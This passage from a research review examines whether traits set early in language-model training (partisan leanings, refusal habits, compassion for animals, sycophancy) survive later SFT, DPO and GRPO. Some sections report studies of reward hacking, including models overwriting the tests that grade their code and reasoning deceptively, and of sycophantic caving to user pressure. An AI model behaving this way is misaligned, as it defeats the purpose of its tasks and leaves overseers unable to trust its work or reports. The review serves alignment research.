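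Liu and colleagues tested whether further training could remove a preference, using 11 versions of a Llama model whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. They trained each version on every mixture of partisan examples, using either SFT or DPO. A second round of SFT worked whatever the model's initial preference, and the models reached balance when 40% to 60% of the new examples were Democratic. After DPO on balanced data, the models stayed close to where they had started. Those with extreme preferences needed a clear majority of examples opposing them to reach balance.

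The training objectives can explain this difference. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and a share *p* of the examples favours A. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the model's odds of answering A. SFT fits the examples best when the model gives A with probability *p*, so it aims for

ℓ = log[p/(1 − p)],

whatever the model answered before. DPO predicts which answer the data will favour from how far the model has moved away from its reference, which here is the model at the start of the stage. If ℓ₀ is the reference model's log-odds and β is a positive setting, the predicted chance that the data favour A is

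1/(1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀))).

This prediction fits the data best when it equals *p*, which gives

ℓ = ℓ₀ + (1/β) log[p/(1 − p)].

With balanced data the last term is zero, so the DPO loss is lowest when the model's preference stays where it was. If the model favours A by 99 to 1 and β is 0.1, 61% of the comparisons must favour B to bring the model to even odds. If it favours A by a million to 1, the required share rises to 80%.

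GRPO on balanced data doesn't push a model back toward balance either. Liu and colleagues' program drew one target answer for each question and rewarded whichever of the model's eight answers matched it. If each side is the target half the time, both get the same reward on average. If most targets oppose the model's leaning, the opposing answer does get more reward on average, but a model that almost never gives that answer usually gets the same reward for all eight and, as with questions that are too hard, learns nothing.

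Some models never reached balance, whatever the final mixture.

| Stages after the first SFT | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| DPO alone or GRPO alone | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

A KL penalty can't explain the failures under GRPO, because Liu and colleagues had switched it off. A lack of varied answers is a more plausible cause, especially when DPO comes first, since DPO made the models much more certain of their answers. The models in the last two rows had also gone through two one-sided stages before the correction, instead of one, which may account for some of their resistance. OLMo's complete recovery in the last row shows that the order of methods doesn't have the same effect in every model.

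A one-sided first stage also made models less likely to change their answers when prompted to. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard earlier instructions and give the opposing group's answer. Among two-stage models that ended up leaning Democratic, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched 39% of the relevant answers, compared with 14% for those that had already leaned Democratic and 2% for those that had leaned Republican. The last group had reversed its first-stage opinion, so the persistence of that opinion alone can't explain the resistance. One-sided training may instead have made the models less responsive to the rest of the prompt.

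The opinions also passed to other models through answers to unrelated questions. Liu and colleagues picked Llama models with opposite leanings as teachers and had each answer 5,000 questions from a test of what words refer to, a test of general knowledge or a set of school mathematics problems. They then trained three smaller student models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on these answers. In every comparison, a teacher's students agreed more with the group that teacher favoured than the opposing teacher's students did.

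This held even for survey questions that had not been in the teachers' training data. The opinions transferred to Qwen and OLMo students as well as a Llama one, though most weakly to Qwen. A habit of picking certain option numbers might explain some of the transfer through multiple-choice answers, but it is less likely to explain the transfer through written mathematics solutions. The students had no further training after distillation, so it is unknown how long their new leanings would last.

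### Differences that appear only when training continues

Early training can have effects that ordinary tests don't detect. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro made six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters. They finished pretraining each copy on a different 500 million tokens of text, about 1% of the amount it had been trained on so far. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO, which favoured helpful answers.

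After SFT, the safety copy refused harmful requests no more often than the web copy. DPO then made both refuse less often, as a side effect of training them to be helpful. The safety copy's refusal rate fell by 24.0 percentage points and the web copy's by 32.2, averaged over three tests and three seeds. The difference between the two drops was about 16 points on one test and 3 to 5 on the other two.

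The same difference appeared after GRPO training on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The two copies learned the task equally well, but the safety copy's refusal rate fell by 6 points and the web copy's by 17. The difference also appeared in Pythia, another model of the same size, though its two copies started with different refusal rates.

The content of the final text mattered. Another copy of the model was trained on essays and guidelines about how AI models ought to behave, which contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did. This copy gained no consistent protection, so the copy trained on the safety text probably hadn't just memorised phrases such as "I cannot".

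The safety text also had to come last. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. During DPO, refusal fell by about 21 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and by about 36 in the copy trained on it first. Training on 500 million tokens of web text after the safety text was therefore enough to remove the protection.

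The effect was smaller the more text the model had been trained on before the final window. The same 500 million tokens gave 9.1 points of protection after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. (The 9.1 is higher than the 8.2 above because it includes test prompts that overlapped with the safety text.) The 3.0-point result varied so much between seeds that the true effect could be zero. The window would have to contain 40 billion tokens to make up 1% of 4 trillion.

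The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. A broad tendency to refuse survived, rather than a better ability to tell which requests are dangerous.

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found a similar hidden effect on skills. They mixed texts about music into the pretraining of some small models, then trained all of them on music texts until they stopped improving. Early exposure made almost no difference at that point, but after further training on chemistry, the models with early exposure had forgotten less about music. The advantage persisted when both groups had seen the same total amount of music text.

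Later training may redirect what a model has learned without deleting it. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that, in controlled settings, information irrelevant to the reward usually stayed recoverable from a model's internal states. This makes a hidden effect of early training more plausible, but recoverable information need not influence behaviour again.

### Traits that fade

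Later training can remove most of an early trait. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues tested how training on invented documents affected Anthropic's models. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set described Claude as always reward hacking when it could, and another described Claude as never doing it. Neither set included examples of the behaviour.

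In a base version of Claude Haiku, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. Hu and colleagues then applied several kinds of realistic later training. Attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code fell to zero or nearly zero. Deceptive reasoning returned to normal after every kind of training but one, which left it slightly higher, at 1.5% compared with 0.1%.

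Milder effects sometimes persisted, such as a small increase in reward hacking or in agreeing with a user's politics. These effects were more common after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because supervised training uses text from outside the model, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers. They also note that developers normally use both in turn, which would probably remove more of these effects.

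Like the safety text, documents about a reward-hacking Claude changed how models responded to later training, even after the trait seemed to have gone. After supervised training for helpfulness, the models rarely reasoned about how to maximise reward, whether or not they had been trained on the documents. Hu and colleagues then trained them on tasks that rewarded both honest and hacked solutions. Reward hacking increased in every model, but those trained on the documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

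How much a trait fades may depend on the subject of the later training. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had been trained on 3,000 invented texts about compassion for animals. It scored 60% on a test of moral reasoning about animals. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 general requests reduced the score to 36%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 coding problems instead, the model scored 65%, not significantly different from the start. Seawell et al. suggest that general requests interfere more with values because they are closer in subject to those values than coding problems are.

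That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not include a Llama trained without the compassion texts, so it can't show how much of the score came from them. The test also had only 30 questions, all in English. After general SFT, the model did worse on a broader test of moral reasoning too, so the SFT may have made its answers to moral questions worse overall, without weakening compassion in particular.

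Seawell and colleagues also describe work by Tice and colleagues, who found that adding text about well-behaved AI to pretraining cut a measure of misalignment from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced this benefit.

### Does a trait grow when a model trains on its own answers?

If a model's outputs become training data for its successors, a small bias could grow with each generation. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and a mystical tone they called "bliss". For each trait, they trained a first model to show it, then trained each new model on the previous model's answers.

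With SFT, every generation started from the original model, so the trait could survive only through the answers. It usually faded or stayed about the same. When each generation provided enough examples, the mystical tone lasted for at least 20 generations without growing stronger.

Traits rarely grew, and their growth was hard to reproduce. A superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but almost disappeared when it had trained on 26. It did not grow in any of ten repeats of the 24-example case with new random seeds. When models trained on free-form documents instead of chat answers, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Models in which a trait did grow often became incoherent, and some wrote almost nothing but emojis.

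DPO gave a different result. Roe and colleagues trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, and started each round from the latest version. Traits often grew, while the answers usually stayed coherent. Under the DPO formula, each round moves the model away from its reference, and the result becomes the reference for the next round, so the shifts can add up. When every round started from the original model instead, the growth almost always disappeared.

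These results don't show that a value disappears from a model's weights during later training. Each new model had fresh weights under SFT, and the data favoured the trait in every round of continued DPO. The experiments are also small, with 12 test questions for each trait.

### Keeping the tendency but changing where it appears

A trait can survive on average while the situations that trigger it change. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined 741 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different points in training) from 30 models and their earlier stages. Sycophancy here means changing an answer to suit a user who has offered no new evidence.

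In their main test, the model read a short account of someone's action, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers supplied the model's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The researchers measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

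Most models were already sycophantic before supervised fine-tuning. At the end of the first pretraining stage, disagreement made OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict. This effect rose to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of a new stage that included instructions and answers. Across 29 models, the effect typically changed by 11 points between the end of pretraining and the released model, increasing in some models and decreasing in others.

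But the base model's behavior was little help in predicting which questions would make the released model give in to pressure. Huang and Cai first predicted this from how often each checkpoint changed its verdict without pressure, then added the checkpoint's response to pressure as a second predictor. For the typical base model, the second predictor removed only 3% of the remaining error. For Tülu 3, a Llama-based model, it removed 85% when taken from the checkpoint after preference training and 19% when taken from a different model with the same base.

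Hermes 3 and Meta's instruction-trained Llama came from the same base model, but they responded differently to disagreement on the peanut question. Disagreement raised the chance that the model changed its verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's Llama. A developer who tested only average sycophancy would miss this difference.

Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept much more of their original pattern. In five such versions of OLMo 3, accounting for the base model's response to pressure removed 33% to 94% of the remaining error. This fits earlier work, summarised in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), which found that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to produce a model close to the starting one.

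Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve early traits, though. Seawell and colleagues found that GRPO on 1,500 prompts reduced the animal-compassion score more than SFT did. And Huang and Cai's evidence is observational. The models they compared differed in data, methods and length of training, so we can't tell which of these changed the pattern.

### Would longer training remove what is left?

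More training should help only if it pushes against the early value and has not yet reached the point where that push stops.

| Later training | What more of it should do to an early opinion |
|---|---|
| SFT on a balanced set of opinions | Replace it with an even mixture |
| DPO with a fixed reference and mixed preferences | Shift it by a limited amount |
| DPO that takes the latest model as its reference each round | Shift it again in every round |
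| GRPO with a KL penalty | Shift it until the penalty balances the reward |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | Replace it if another answer earns more and the model samples that answer |
| Training on an unrelated task | Change it only as a side effect |

Differences in the later training account for much of the apparent conflict. Standard preference data hardly opposed the stances that Bhatia and colleagues measured, so those stances could last without being deeply fixed. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a second round of SFT directly opposed an opinion and replaced it. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the later rewards did nothing to maintain the refusals, and the final pretraining text affected how quickly they disappeared.

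It is harder to tell how the length of later training matters, because these studies stop after a fixed amount of it. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, most of the changes during ordinary preference training were nearly complete within the first 14% to 42% of that stage. More of the same training would therefore probably have changed little, but different data might have changed a lot. Lu and colleagues did not report whether the gap in refusals would close if DPO continued until both copies had stopped changing. Their result therefore shows path dependence at the end of a normal training run, but does not establish that the difference is permanent.

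*The Finetuner's Fallacy* also cites findings that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour learned later. That may hold for behaviour that appears throughout a very large body of text, but it is less likely to hold for behaviour learned from a few thousand added documents, or during a short period of training followed by more web text.

Most of the controlled experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. The Gemini comparison and Anthropic's tests involved production models or realistic training, but neither systematically varied the order and length of the training stages. The survey and stance measures, and Lu and colleagues' count of typical refusal phrases, also don't test how a model would act while carrying out a task.
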